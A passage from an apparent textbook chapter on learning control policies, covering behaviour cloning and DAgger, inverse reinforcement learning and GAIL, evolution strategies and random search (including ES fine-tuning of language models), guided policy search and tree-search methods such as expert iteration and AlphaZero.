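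The cause is distribution shift. A small steering error moves the car slightly off-centre, where the images differ from those in the recordings. The policy is less accurate on unfamiliar images, so its next error is likely to be larger, which moves the car somewhere even less familiar. In ordinary supervised learning, errors don't compound this way because one wrong prediction has no effect on the next input. The held-out error stays low because it measures accuracy only in places where the person drove.

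In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) bounded how much worse a clone can perform than the expert it copies. Suppose a run has T steps, each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the clone disagrees with the expert on an average fraction ε of the states the expert visits. The clone's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε. If each mistake affected only its own step, the excess would be at most Tε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the two limits are 10 and 0.1.

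The worst case occurs when all the mistakes fall on the first step. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then means a 10% chance of a mistake at step one. If the car never returns to the road after a mistake, it spends an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps off the road. If the same errors are spread evenly over the run, the average is 4.9 steps, about half the worst case but still about 50 times what it would be if mistakes didn't compound.

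These are worst cases, and many systems can recover from mistakes. If the car always returned to normal driving within five steps of an error, the excess cost would be at most about 5 × 100 × 0.001 = 0.5. *An Invitation to Imitation* therefore suggests interpreting T as the time over which a mistake can spread, which may be much shorter than the run. In the one-dimensional example, a small error in k has very little effect. A clone with k = 0.64 instead of 0.618 still brings the position to zero, at an extra cost of less than 0.1%.

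### DAgger

The policy needs examples from the states that its own mistakes lead to, but more human driving adds examples from places the data already covers. Ross and Bagnell first proposed training a separate policy for each time step. The first policy learns from ordinary demonstrations. It then acts at step one, the expert takes over, and the second policy learns from what the expert does at step two. Later policies are trained the same way. Each policy trains on the kinds of states in which it will act, so the excess cost falls to the order of Tε when the expert can quickly correct a mistake. But a drive with thousands of steps would need thousands of policies.

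Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) replaced these with a single policy that they retrain repeatedly. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. Train a first policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert which action would have been right in each of those states. The expert's answers become training labels but don't control the system.
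4. Add the new pairs to all the earlier data.
5. Train a new policy on the whole collection and return to step 2.

If the policy drifts towards the edge of the track, the next round's data include examples of how to steer back from there. Keeping the old data prevents the new policy from forgetting what it learned earlier. In the original version, the expert can also control some steps in early rounds, when the learned policy is still poor.

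In the guarantee, ε is now the error that the best available policy makes on the combined data from all rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. After enough rounds, at least one of the trained policies has an excess cost of about uTε. With ε = 0.001, T = 100 and u = 3, this is 0.3. The proof assumes a no-regret learner, meaning one whose average error over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. The guarantee doesn't necessarily cover the last policy. *An Invitation to Imitation* prefers either a random mixture of all the trained policies or the one that does best on validation data, but notes that the last policy is often good enough in practice.

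DAgger doesn't help with mistakes that the expert can't undo. If one wrong step takes a robot over a cliff, u is as large as T and the bound is T²ε again. The two bounds also measure ε on different data. DAgger's data include awkward states that the expert would never have reached, and a simple policy may be unable to fit them all. Formal no-regret results exist for linear predictors and some other simple learners, but the evidence for deep networks is experimental.

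In the driving game, DAgger needed no more expert labels than plain cloning and soon brought the number of falls per lap close to zero. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell also tested it on Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state. This expert jumped over obstacles from a distance, so its recordings didn't show what to do when standing right against one, and the plain clone often got stuck there. DAgger collected examples of this situation.

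A later experiment used a small drone in a forest. The policy took features such as apparent motion and colour from the camera image and predicted the sideways speed that a human pilot would choose. *An Invitation to Imitation* reports that the drone avoided trees nearly as well as the pilot. In many of the crashes, the drone dodged a tree, the tree left the camera's view, and the drone hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. DAgger can't correct this if the policy has no memory, because the right action depends on a tree that is no longer in the image.

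DAgger's main practical difficulty is how much it requires of the expert. Twenty rounds of 1,000 steps require 20,000 labels, and the expert has to supply them for states that only appear once the policy is running. A planning program can do this easily, but people find it awkward to name the right steering angle while the car does something else. Letting a half-trained policy control a real vehicle can also be dangerous. In HG-DAgger (2019), a human supervisor takes over when the situation looks unsafe, and the algorithm learns from those corrections. This is easier for people, but someone still has to watch.

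### Inferring the expert's goal

A cloned policy copies the demonstrator's actions, which may be wrong in a new place even if the goal is the same. A driver's steering angles on one road don't fit another, although the driver wants to stay in lane and avoid collisions on both. Inverse RL therefore looks for a reward that would explain the demonstrations. A planner or an RL algorithm can then use that reward to choose actions in the new place.

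The problem goes back to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which linear controllers are optimal for some quadratic cost. In the running example, let each step cost x² + ru², where r is the unknown weight on effort. The Riccati equation becomes P² = P + r and the optimal gain is k = 1/P, so r = (1 − k)/k². A gain of k = 0.618 gives r = 1, and k = 0.5 gives r = 2. An expert who uses k = 0.27 acts as if effort mattered about ten times as much as it does to one who uses 0.618. Every gain between 0 and 2 brings the position to zero, but no positive r gives a gain of 1 or more, so some workable controllers are not optimal for any cost of this form.

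The textbook chapter uses the older name, inverse optimal control, because these methods usually assume that only the cost function is unknown, whereas in RL the dynamics are unknown too.

In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) treated problems with a finite number of states. For a given policy, they derived the inequalities that a reward must satisfy for the policy to be optimal. Many rewards satisfy them, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all behaviour equally good. To choose among these rewards, they looked for the one that makes the expert's action better than the next-best action by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. But preferring the widest margin is an assumption, and whether it recovers what the expert wanted can't be checked from the demonstrations.

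Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a good policy doesn't require the true reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, w·φ(x), such as being in the right-hand lane or touching another car. The expected return of a policy is then w·μ, where μ is the discounted total of each feature that the policy collects on average. If the policy's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, then

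|w·μ − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ε,

where μ_E is the expert's total. Whatever the true weights are, as long as their length ‖w‖ is at most 1, the policy performs within ε of the expert.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the weights that most favour the expert over all the policies found so far and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops when no weights give the expert an advantage of more than ε. In a driving simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for it to reproduce several driving styles, including a "nasty" one that collided with as many cars as possible. The method copies the demonstrated preferences, good or bad, but only those that the chosen features describe.

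People don't always choose the best action, so in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) assumed that better routes are more likely but not certain. When the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(w·φ(τ)), where φ(τ) is the sum of the features along it and w is their weights. If one route has a score w·φ(τ) of −10 and the only alternative has a score of −11, people take the first 73% of the time under this model. Of all the distributions that match the expert's average features, this one has the highest entropy, so it adds as few other assumptions as possible.

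Training raises the likelihood of the demonstrations by moving the weights in the direction μ_E − E[φ], the expert's average features minus those the current model predicts. If the real drivers use highways more than the model predicts, the weight on highways goes up. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the model to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On average, 79% of the length of its most likely route matched the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that assumes drivers take the fastest route.

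Each of these training loops includes a control problem. To test whether a proposed reward explains the expert's behaviour, the algorithm has to compute how someone pursuing that reward would act, and repeat this each time the reward changes. If the dynamics are known, a planner can do this. Roboticists took this approach with Crusher, a six-wheeled off-road vehicle described in *An Invitation to Imitation*. Crusher's planner needed a cost for crossing each kind of ground. These costs are difficult to specify by hand, so the researchers learned them from demonstrations. The vehicle covered thousands of kilometres, typically with 0.5 to 10 kilometres between human-supplied waypoints, and its route planning used no RL. If the dynamics are unknown, the inner step usually has to be RL, with all the trials that it requires.

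### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL), removed the need to solve the inner problem completely at every step. Their method trains two networks in turn. The discriminator D(x, u) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the policy rather than the expert, and the policy π tries to make this impossible to tell. The objective is

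min over π, max over D of E_π[log D(x, u)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(x, u))] − λH(π),

where E_π and E_expert are averages over the pairs that the policy and the expert produce. H(π) measures how random the policy's actions are, and λ sets how strongly the objective favours randomness. When the two sets of pairs are identical, the best discriminator outputs ½ everywhere.

Ordinary gradient methods can train the discriminator, because the objective depends directly on its outputs, but not the policy, whose actions also determine which states it reaches through unknown dynamics. GAIL therefore runs the policy, treats log D(x, u) as the cost of each step, and improves the policy with an RL algorithm. This gives it an advantage over plain cloning. A car that has drifted off-centre produces pairs that look unlike the expert's, so returning to the expert's usual states lowers the cost, even though no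 demonstration shows how to get there.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, including a walking humanoid. It almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with only a few demonstrations, and it beat cloning on nearly every task. The comparison put cloning at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers kept only about 50 of the up to 1,000 state-action pairs in each demonstration, while GAIL could also run as many trials as it needed. They acknowledged that GAIL needs little expert data but a lot of interaction with the environment. That trade-off may not be worthwhile on a robot that can break things.

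### When cloning is enough

For more than a decade, the T² bound was the standard argument for DAgger and other interactive methods. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for long runs isn't inherent in cloning. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, −log π(u|x), which is also used to train language models to predict the next word. Their bound does not depend on T if the total return stays within a fixed range R and the set of candidate policies isn't too complex.

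The reason is clearest in the simplest case, where the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the learner chooses from a finite set of |Π| policies that includes the expert's own.

1. Take a candidate that departs from the expert at least once in a fraction ρ of the expert's runs. The chance that it agrees with every step of n independent demonstrations is (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ρn).
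2. The chance that any such candidate agrees with all of the demonstrations is therefore at most |Π|e^(−ρn).
3. Setting this chance equal to a small number δ gives ρ = ln(|Π|/δ)/n.

With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, ρ is 1.8%. A clone that matches the data stays on the expert's path until its first departure, so at most 1.8% of its own runs contain a departure. The excess cost is therefore at most ρR, however long the runs are. If the only cost is 1 for failing the task, then R = 1 and the excess is at most 0.018. If each of 100 steps can add a cost of 1, then R = 100 and the excess is at most 1.8. In this second case, the bound grows linearly with the number of steps T instead of quadratically.

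This doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who held the error per step fixed as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues held the number of demonstrations fixed, and a longer demonstration contains more examples. If a fraction ρ of runs contains one mistake, the error per step is ε = ρ/T, so T²ε equals Tρ. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, consulting the expert during training can't improve on their result, though it can for particular sets of policies. When the expert acts at random, the excess cost may shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, but the bound still doesn't grow with T if R is fixed.

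The argument requires that some candidate can match the expert exactly, which is plausible for a choice among a few buttons or a list of words. A steering angle, however, is continuous. A clone that outputs 3.001 degrees instead of 3 has departed from the expert, and almost every clone departs at almost every step. ρ is then close to 1, and the bound is uninformative. The clone's performance depends instead on whether the system shrinks small errors or makes them grow.

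Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, T, which is much worse than growth proportional to T². This can happen even if the system is stable, so that the effect of a disturbance dies away quickly, and the expert's policy is smooth and deterministic.

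This is partly because narrow demonstrations don't show how to respond to an error. Suppose a vehicle has a sideways offset y that follows yₜ₊₁ = 0.5yₜ + v, where v is the correction. Without correction, the offset halves at each step. The expert stays exactly at y = 0 and always chooses v = 0. A clone learns v = cy + 0.001, which is off by only 0.001 on the expert's data. Every demonstration has y = 0, so the slope c doesn't affect the training error and could be anything. With c = 0, the offset settles at a harmless 0.002. With c = 1, it grows by more than half at each step and passes 6 after 20 steps.

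In this small example, a designer could prefer c = 0. The proof uses systems with several state variables, where no such default is safe. Two systems can produce the same demonstrations but need different responses to an error, so no single smooth response works in both. The result applies to every algorithm that learns only from the expert's data, including offline RL.

The theorem covers smooth, deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and demonstrations that stay in a narrow region. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a policy can avoid the exponential growth if it is non-smooth, uses memory or adds randomness that depends strongly on the state. They suggest this helps explain the success of diffusion policies and of action chunking, in which a robot policy chooses a short sequence of actions at a time. Sufficiently varied demonstrations also help. Human demonstrations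 usually contain small errors and corrections, which may be why cloning often works better than the worst case implies. ALVINN's shifted images supplied the same kind of variety artificially.

The driving game meets neither of the conditions that make plain cloning safe in the 2024 analysis. Its steering is continuous, and a linear function of the screen image is unlikely to match a person's steering exactly. *An Invitation to Imitation* says it is generally far too strict to assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy. When that assumption is false, more demonstrations may not remove the remaining error, and data on how to recover are more useful than more recordings of good driving.

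## Evolution and random search over policies, 1990s to 2026

Policy search requires only a score for each complete run, without identifying which actions produced it. It doesn't require a model, which is needed to calculate a controller, or a person to copy who can already do the task. The simplest version is to try whole policies at random and keep the best.

Drawing policy parameters at random becomes impractical as the number of parameters grows. If every parameter has to fall within the right tenth of its range, a random draw succeeds once in 10 tries with one parameter and once in 10 billion with ten. Practical methods therefore improve existing candidates by making small random changes to them.

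### Evolved networks

In the 1990s, researchers often trained neural-network controllers with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of networks, discard the low scorers, and replace them with mutated or recombined copies of the best. Karl Sims (1994) evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures together, and some of them moved by exploiting faults in the simulator.

NEAT, which Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen published in 2002, evolves a network's wiring as well as its weights. It starts with networks that have no hidden units, then adds units and connections by mutation. Networks with new structures compete mainly with similar networks, which gives their weights time to improve. A later version, HyperNEAT, evolves a small network that computes the weights of a larger one. Its results on Atari games were uneven. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to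 Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) lists HyperNEAT scores of 25,275 on Centipede, where a deep Q-learning network scored 3,773, and 2.8 on Breakout, where the deep Q-learning network scored 304.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) date from the work of Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel in Germany in the 1960s and 1970s. The version that Salimans and colleagues used at OpenAI keeps one set of parameters θ and repeats three steps:

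1. Draw n random vectors ε₁, …, εₙ from a standard normal distribution. Each has one entry per parameter.
2. Run the policy with parameters θ + σεᵢ for a whole episode and record its return Fᵢ. The number σ sets the size of the perturbations.
3. Average the perturbations, weighted by their returns, and move θ in that direction: θ ← θ + α · (1/(nσ)) · Σ Fᵢεᵢ, where α is the step size.

In the running example, suppose the search starts from k = 0.5 with σ = 0.1 and draws ε = 1 and ε = −1. The two copies have gains of 0.6 and 0.4 and total costs of 1.619 and 1.813, so their returns are −1.619 and −1.813. The weighted average is (−1.619 + 1.813)/(2 × 0.1) ≈ 0.97. With α = 0.1, k rises to 0.597 and the cost falls from 1.667 to 1.619, just above the minimum of 1.618.

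On average, the update follows the gradient of the mean score of the policies near θ. Averaging helps when the score jumps, for example when a landing earns 1 and a crash earns 0. A tiny change to θ usually leaves such a score unchanged, but the fraction of nearby policies that land varies smoothly with θ.

Policy-gradient RL adds randomness to the actions. With T actions in a run, its gradient estimate contains a sum of T random terms, so its variance grows roughly in proportion to T. Evolution strategies (ES) perturb the policy's parameters once per run, so the variance of their estimate doesn't grow with T in this way. RL can reduce its variance by discounting later rewards or learning a value function, but either can bias the estimate. Salimans and colleagues therefore recommend ES for long runs in which actions have lasting effects and no good value estimate is available.

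They also found a way to spread the work over many computers. If each machine has the others' random seeds, it can reconstruct their perturbations, so the machines have to send only their returns, each a single number. RL systems that share gradients have to send a number for every parameter.

ES beat A3C, an actor-critic RL method, on 23 of 51 Atari games and lost on the other 28. It used about three times as many game frames but roughly the same amount of computation, because it needs no backpropagation (the backward pass that computes a network's gradients). Training ES took about an hour per game on 720 processor cores. Scores on individual games differed greatly. On Kangaroo, ES scored 11,200 and A3C scored 106, while on Breakout, ES scored 9.5 and A3C scored 552.

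The researchers also compared ES with TRPO, a policy-gradient method, on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. To match TRPO's final performance, ES needed between 0.3 times as much simulated experience (for a swimmer) and 7.9 times as much (for a two-legged walker). ES trained a humanoid to walk in about 11 hours on one 18-core machine and in 10 minutes on 1,440 cores. Some ES runs produced humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, which the researchers never saw with TRPO.

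ES was also sensitive to how the network represented the policy. On some Atari games, most perturbed networks chose the same action whatever was on the screen, so their scores were no use for improving the policy. Rescaling the signals inside the network fixed this.

### Random search and the RL benchmarks

In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) simplified the method further. Their policy is a single matrix that multiplies the state, with no neural network. For each random direction δ, they run the policy with parameters θ + νδ and θ − νδ, where ν is a small number, and move θ along δ in proportion to the difference in reward. They also divide each step by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescale every state variable to a similar range, and ignore the directions that gave the lowest rewards.

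The table compares the best version of random search on each task with the better of two RL methods, natural policy gradient and TRPO. It gives the average number of episodes needed to reach a target reward.

| Simulated robot | Random search | Better RL method |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 100 | 1,450 |
| Hopper | 1,973 | 8,640 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,707 | 4,250 |
| Walker2d | 24,000 | 14,250 |
| Ant | 20,800 | 30,000 |
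| Humanoid | 142,600 | about 130,000 |

After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, random search had a reward of 5,024, while soft actor-critic, a newer RL method, had about 11,500. But random search needed little computation. On the humanoid, it typically reached the target in 21 minutes on 48 cores, or 16 core-hours, compared with 240 core-hours for the fast ES run.

If a linear policy can do well on all six tasks, a high score on them doesn't show that a method can train complicated policies. Researchers commonly reported results from only three to six random seeds. Mania and colleagues ran 100 per task and found their method succeeded about 70% of the time on five of the tasks but only 20% on Walker2d. They also argued that published sample counts are misleading because they leave out the runs spent on tuning. The third refinement reduced their own Walker2d count from 89,600 episodes to 24,000,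 but it added another setting to tune.

The humanoid's reward also included 5 points for every step without a fall, so standing still for 1,000 steps earned nearly 5,000 points, well above the 2,500 that some earlier papers had used as a target. Random search readily found policies that stood still, and the researchers had to remove the bonus during training to get the robots to walk.

They proposed the linear quadratic regulator with unknown dynamics as a better-understood test, because the best possible performance is known. On an unstable system with three state variables, random search found nearly optimal controllers without a model. However, fitting a linear model to the data and solving the Riccati equation took orders of magnitude fewer samples, so random search is very inefficient when the model is easy to learn.

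### Why large networks seemed out of reach

Perturbing a policy's parameters rather than its actions looks attractive when the policy is small and the run is long. *Exploration in Action Space* (2020) gives an example in which perturbing the actions is a random search in 6,000 dimensions, while perturbing the parameters is a search in only 17. For a network with billions of parameters, the parameter search has more dimensions than the action search.

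*EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) shows that if the score is roughly linear near θ, the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is (d + 1)/N times the squared length of the true gradient, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of random directions, each tried with both signs. With a billion parameters and 30 directions, the error is typically about 5,800 times as long as the true gradient. Storage was a second obstacle, since a straightforward implementation needs a full set of altered weights for every candidate.

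But the calculation counts errors in all directions equally, even though many directions may not affect the score. Salimans and colleagues had illustrated this with a linear model that receives every input twice. It has twice as many parameters, but the problem is no harder, and ES behaves identically once the noise and step size are halved. The difficulty depends on how many directions affect the score, and nobody knew whether that number was small for a large pretrained network.

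### Language models

A language model is also a policy, because its observation is the text so far and its action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune all the parameters of models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They tried only 30 perturbed models per update. To save memory, they stored random seeds instead of perturbations and altered the weights one layer at a time, restoring them after each test.

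The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. The researchers compared ES with PPO and GRPO, RL algorithms widely used on language models. With the same number of training evaluations, ES raised the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 10% to 60.5%, while the best RL result was 32.5%. Across seven models, the average gain was 36 percentage points for ES and 21 for GRPO. The researchers used the same ES settings for every model but tuned RL separately for each. They suggest that such a small population may suffice because fine-tuning depends on few effective dimensions, but they didn't test this.

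In a second experiment, the reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct one. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols unless a strong enough penalty kept it close to the original model. ES didn't do this, even without such a penalty. Qiu and colleagues argue that ES rewards a whole neighbourhood of policies, so an isolated trick scores badly. This wouldn't help with a trick that neighbouring policies share, such as the humanoid standing still.

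Running thousands of different perturbed models at once remained slow, because graphics processors work efficiently only when many calculations share the same weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, addressed this with EGGROLL. Instead of a full random matrix, it perturbs each weight matrix M with E = ABᵀ/√r, where A and B are random matrices with only r columns. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 1, this takes 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. The layer's output for an input x becomes

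(M + σE)x = Mx + (σ/√r) A(Bᵀx).

All the candidates share the matrix M, and each candidate's perturbation adds little computation. Training ran at up to 91% of the speed of using the model without training it, and was about a hundred times faster than ordinary evolution strategies for billion-parameter models with large populations. Although each perturbation is very restricted, the weighted average of many can change the matrix in any direction.

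On 16 control and game tasks, EGGROLL did better than ordinary ES on seven, about as well on seven and worse on two. On Countdown, it raised RWKV-7, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, to 35% accuracy, against 23% for GRPO with the same hardware and time. RWKV-7 suits EGGROLL because it needs little memory per answer, so EGGROLL can run 1,024 answers in parallel, compared with GRPO's 64. On Qwen models, which use the more common transformer design, the two methods performed similarly.

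Sarkar and colleagues also trained a small language model from scratch using only integer arithmetic. With about a million candidates per update, the model predicted text better than a similar-sized transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but training it took around 180 times as many GPU-hours. ES therefore looks much more practical for adjusting a pretrained model than for training a new one.

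Later work has mostly narrowed the claimed advantage over RL while making ES faster. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) compared ES with GRPO on four tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, and found similar accuracy but geometrically different solutions. The large margins Qiu and colleagues reported may therefore depend heavily on the models and task they used. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies EGGROLL to networks whose units either fire or stay silent, which makes ordinary gradients hard to use.

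Kaya and Hashemi examined what EGGROLL loses by using such simple perturbations. They constructed a case in which its average update moves away from the best solution, though this can't happen if the score is a quadratic function of the weights. The extra noise is negligible for large matrices, at 0.098% for a width of 4,096. In their language-model tests, more complex perturbations gave no reliable benefit, while quadrupling the perturbation size cut the average reward by 70–100%.

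LOO-ROLL, a variant of EGGROLL, halves the number of runs per perturbation. EGGROLL normally tests each perturbation with both signs, while LOO-ROLL tests it once and compares its score with the average of the other candidates. On a 14-billion-parameter model, LOO-ROLL made 523 updates in the time EGGROLL took to make 200, and its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 52.8%, compared with 44.7% for EGGROLL. The two methods usually performed about the same with equal numbers of evaluations, so the gain came from the extra updates.

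### Searching over readable programs

A policy can also be a short program, which people can read and correct more easily than a neural network. Genetic programming evolves such programs by recombining pieces of a language that its designers define in advance. The choice of pieces limits which programs the search can find, and most random edits make a program worse.

A language model can propose more sensible edits than random mutation. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, built a system called MLES that keeps a pool of 16 Python controllers. At each step it selects parents from the pool, favouring high scorers, and gives a language model their code, a summary of the idea behind each, and in some steps images of how they behaved. Depending on the step, the model invents a different strategy, combines ideas from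 several parents, fixes a visible failure or adjusts a number. MLES then runs the new controller and keeps it if it scores among the best 16. MLES uses the language model only during this search, whereas some other systems have one write code while operating a robot.

Hu and colleagues tested MLES on landing a simulated spacecraft and driving a simulated car from camera images. Using 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, MLES performed comparably to PPO. Each method was allowed 10,000 episodes for the lander and 8,000 for the car. These limits don't account for the cost of the language model or the knowledge it gained in training. Both tasks are popular benchmarks, so its training data probably included controllers for them. The result is good evidence that readable code can match a neural network on simple tasks, but weak evidence about unfamiliar ones.

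### Tuning a few gains

When a controller has only a few adjustable numbers and each test uses real hardware, engineers can choose the tests more carefully with Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the settings tried so far and their costs. The model predicts the cost of each untried setting and the uncertainty of that prediction, and the next test uses a setting that looks likely to have a low cost or to be informative. In the running example, gains of 0.3, 0.6 and 1 had costs of 2.14, 1.62 and 2, so the next test would probably be a little above 0.6. Schoellig and colleagues note that the method needs few trials and can tune almost any type of controller, including PID, LQR and MPC. The controller's structure then determines what guarantees the result has. Bayesian optimisation can also choose operating targets for a chemical plant. Bloor, del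 Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, consider it sufficient when the plant settles much faster than prices or demand change, because each choice is then a separate problem. If they change at similar speeds, each setting affects later options, and the plant needs a method that plans over time.

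## Planners used as teachers, 2013 to 2026

A planner may be too slow to use in deployment, or it may need information that the finished system won't have. Training a neural network to copy the planner's choices can avoid both problems. This is behaviour cloning with a program as the demonstrator, so the extra labels that DAgger needs are easy to obtain.

The main difficulties with this approach are that the network may be unable to reproduce what the planner does and that, if it only copies the planner, it will rarely become much better than the planner.

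### Guided policy search

Sergey Levine and Vladlen Koltun addressed the first difficulty in *Guided Policy Search* (2013). They used differential dynamic programming to generate examples of good movements for simulated robots that swam, hopped, walked and ran. The method combined these examples with the network's own trials to improve an estimate of its return, so this version was RL assisted by a planner. *Exploring Deep and Recurrent Architectures for Optimal Control* (2013) also describes it as an RL algorithm.

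The estimate gave very little weight to movements that the current network was unlikely to produce, so a good plan could have no effect. In *Variational Policy Search via Trajectory Optimization*, Levine and Koltun replaced the estimate with two alternating steps. First, the planner minimises the sum of c(x, u) − log π(u|x) over the movement, where c is the task cost. Supervised learning then fits the network π to the planned actions. The term −log π(u|x) is large when the network assigns an action low probability, so it keeps the plan close to what the network can imitate.

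Suppose that a tree blocks the way and the network can't tell two starting points, A and B, apart. From A, the cost is 1.0 for passing on the left and 1.1 for passing on the right. From B, the costs are reversed. A planner that ignores the network goes left from A and right from B, and a network that averages the two plans drives into the tree. If the network already gives "left" a probability of 60%, the extra term adds 0.51 to the cost of going left and 0.92 to the cost of going right. From B, the cost is then 1.61 for left and 1.92 for right, so the planner goes left from both points. Going left from B is slightly worse than going right, but the network can copy both plans.

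Levine and Koltun tested this on a simulated two-legged walker controlled by a network with only five hidden units. Their method soon learned to walk, while the older version failed even when its planner adapted to the network. DAgger also did poorly on their tasks when it used a fixed plan as the expert. The untrained network strayed far from the planned movement, and at that distance the plan's feedback rule gave large, unhelpful corrections.

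Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015), in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, applied the idea to a PR2, a two-armed research robot. They minimised the teachers' expected cost under the constraint that the teachers and the network choose the same actions, which they enforced gradually. Each round had four steps:

1. Run a simple linear controller, the teacher, on the robot from each of several starting positions.
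2. Fit a local linear dynamics model to the recordings.
3. Improve each teacher with an LQR calculation that limits the change from the last round and penalises disagreement with the network.
4. Train the network to predict the teachers' actions from camera images and joint readings.

The teachers were given the target object's exact position, which was usually known because the robot's other hand was holding the object. The network had to estimate that position from the image. Only the teachers controlled the robot during training, so a half-trained network never ran on it.

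The network had 92,000 parameters, and each task took 156 to 288 trials, or about 15 minutes of robot motion. With the target in new positions, the success rate was 100% for hanging up a coat hanger, 92% for putting a block into a shape-sorting cube, 87% for fitting a toy hammer under a nail and 83% for screwing on a bottle cap. Clutter reduced the bottle-cap rate to 62.5%, and the policies did poorly when the background changed drastically. The method also requires the full state during training, which is hard to measure when objects move freely.

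Levine and colleagues call the teachers' training RL because the teachers improve through trials. Under the working rule, their training is closer to planning with a learned model, since each improvement is calculated from fitted dynamics and the network only imitates the teachers. Montgomery and Levine (2016), in *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent*, derived a simpler version with guaranteed improvement for linear, convex problems. For neural networks, which can't match the teachers exactly, they could only bound the fitting error.

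### Monte Carlo tree search

In board games the rules are an exact dynamics model, but there are far too many possible continuations to check them all. Monte Carlo tree search concentrates on the promising ones. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, describe the standard version, which repeats four steps:

1. Start at the current position and move down the tree of positions explored so far, choosing at each one the move with the highest value of r/n + c√(ln N / n). Here N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, r is the total reward from those tries, and c sets how much to explore.
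2. On reaching a new position, add it to the tree.
3. Play random moves from there to the end of the game.
4. Update the counts and rewards of every move along the path.

Suppose that, after 100 simulations, move A has won 42 of 70 and move B has won 15 of 30. With c = 1, A scores 0.60 + 0.26 = 0.86 and B scores 0.50 + 0.39 = 0.89, so the search tries B next, although A has the higher win rate. When the search ends, the program plays the move it has tried most often.

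### Expert iteration

An earlier network trained on tree-search moves in Atari games had played much worse than the search, even with 800,000 examples. Anthony and colleagues had more success with Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. They trained a network to match the share of the search's simulations that went through each move, not just the final choice. This target penalizes the network only slightly for confusing two moves that are about equally good. A network trained only on the final choices predicted the search's move about as accurately, but the network trained on shares played better by about 50 Elo points. (A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.) Three rounds of DAgger added another 120 points. The network then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, which used 10,000 simulations per move.

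Expert iteration addresses the second difficulty, the limit set by the teacher, by using the network to improve the search. Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to the selection formula for moves that the network rated as likely. The improved search won 97% of its games against the plain search, while a plain search with twice as many simulations won 56%.

The full expert iteration loop collects positions from the network's games, runs the search on each, trains the network on the results, and puts the new network into the search. A version that keeps all its old data but skips the last step is the same as DAgger. Starting from random play, expert iteration produced a program that beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion. It also trained a better network than REINFORCE did.

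### AlphaZero

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a similar loop on a much larger scale. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, p, and a prediction of the result, v. The search uses p to choose which moves to explore and v to judge the positions it reaches, so it doesn't play random games to the end. AlphaZero plays against itself, choosing each move by search, and trains the network to minimise

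l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

Here π is the search's distribution over moves, based on how often it tried each one, and z is the result of the game: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

| Term | Effect | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|
| (z − v)² | Makes the predicted result match the actual one | Results of AlphaZero's own games |
| −πᵀ log p | Makes the network's move probabilities match the search's | The search, as in supervised imitation |
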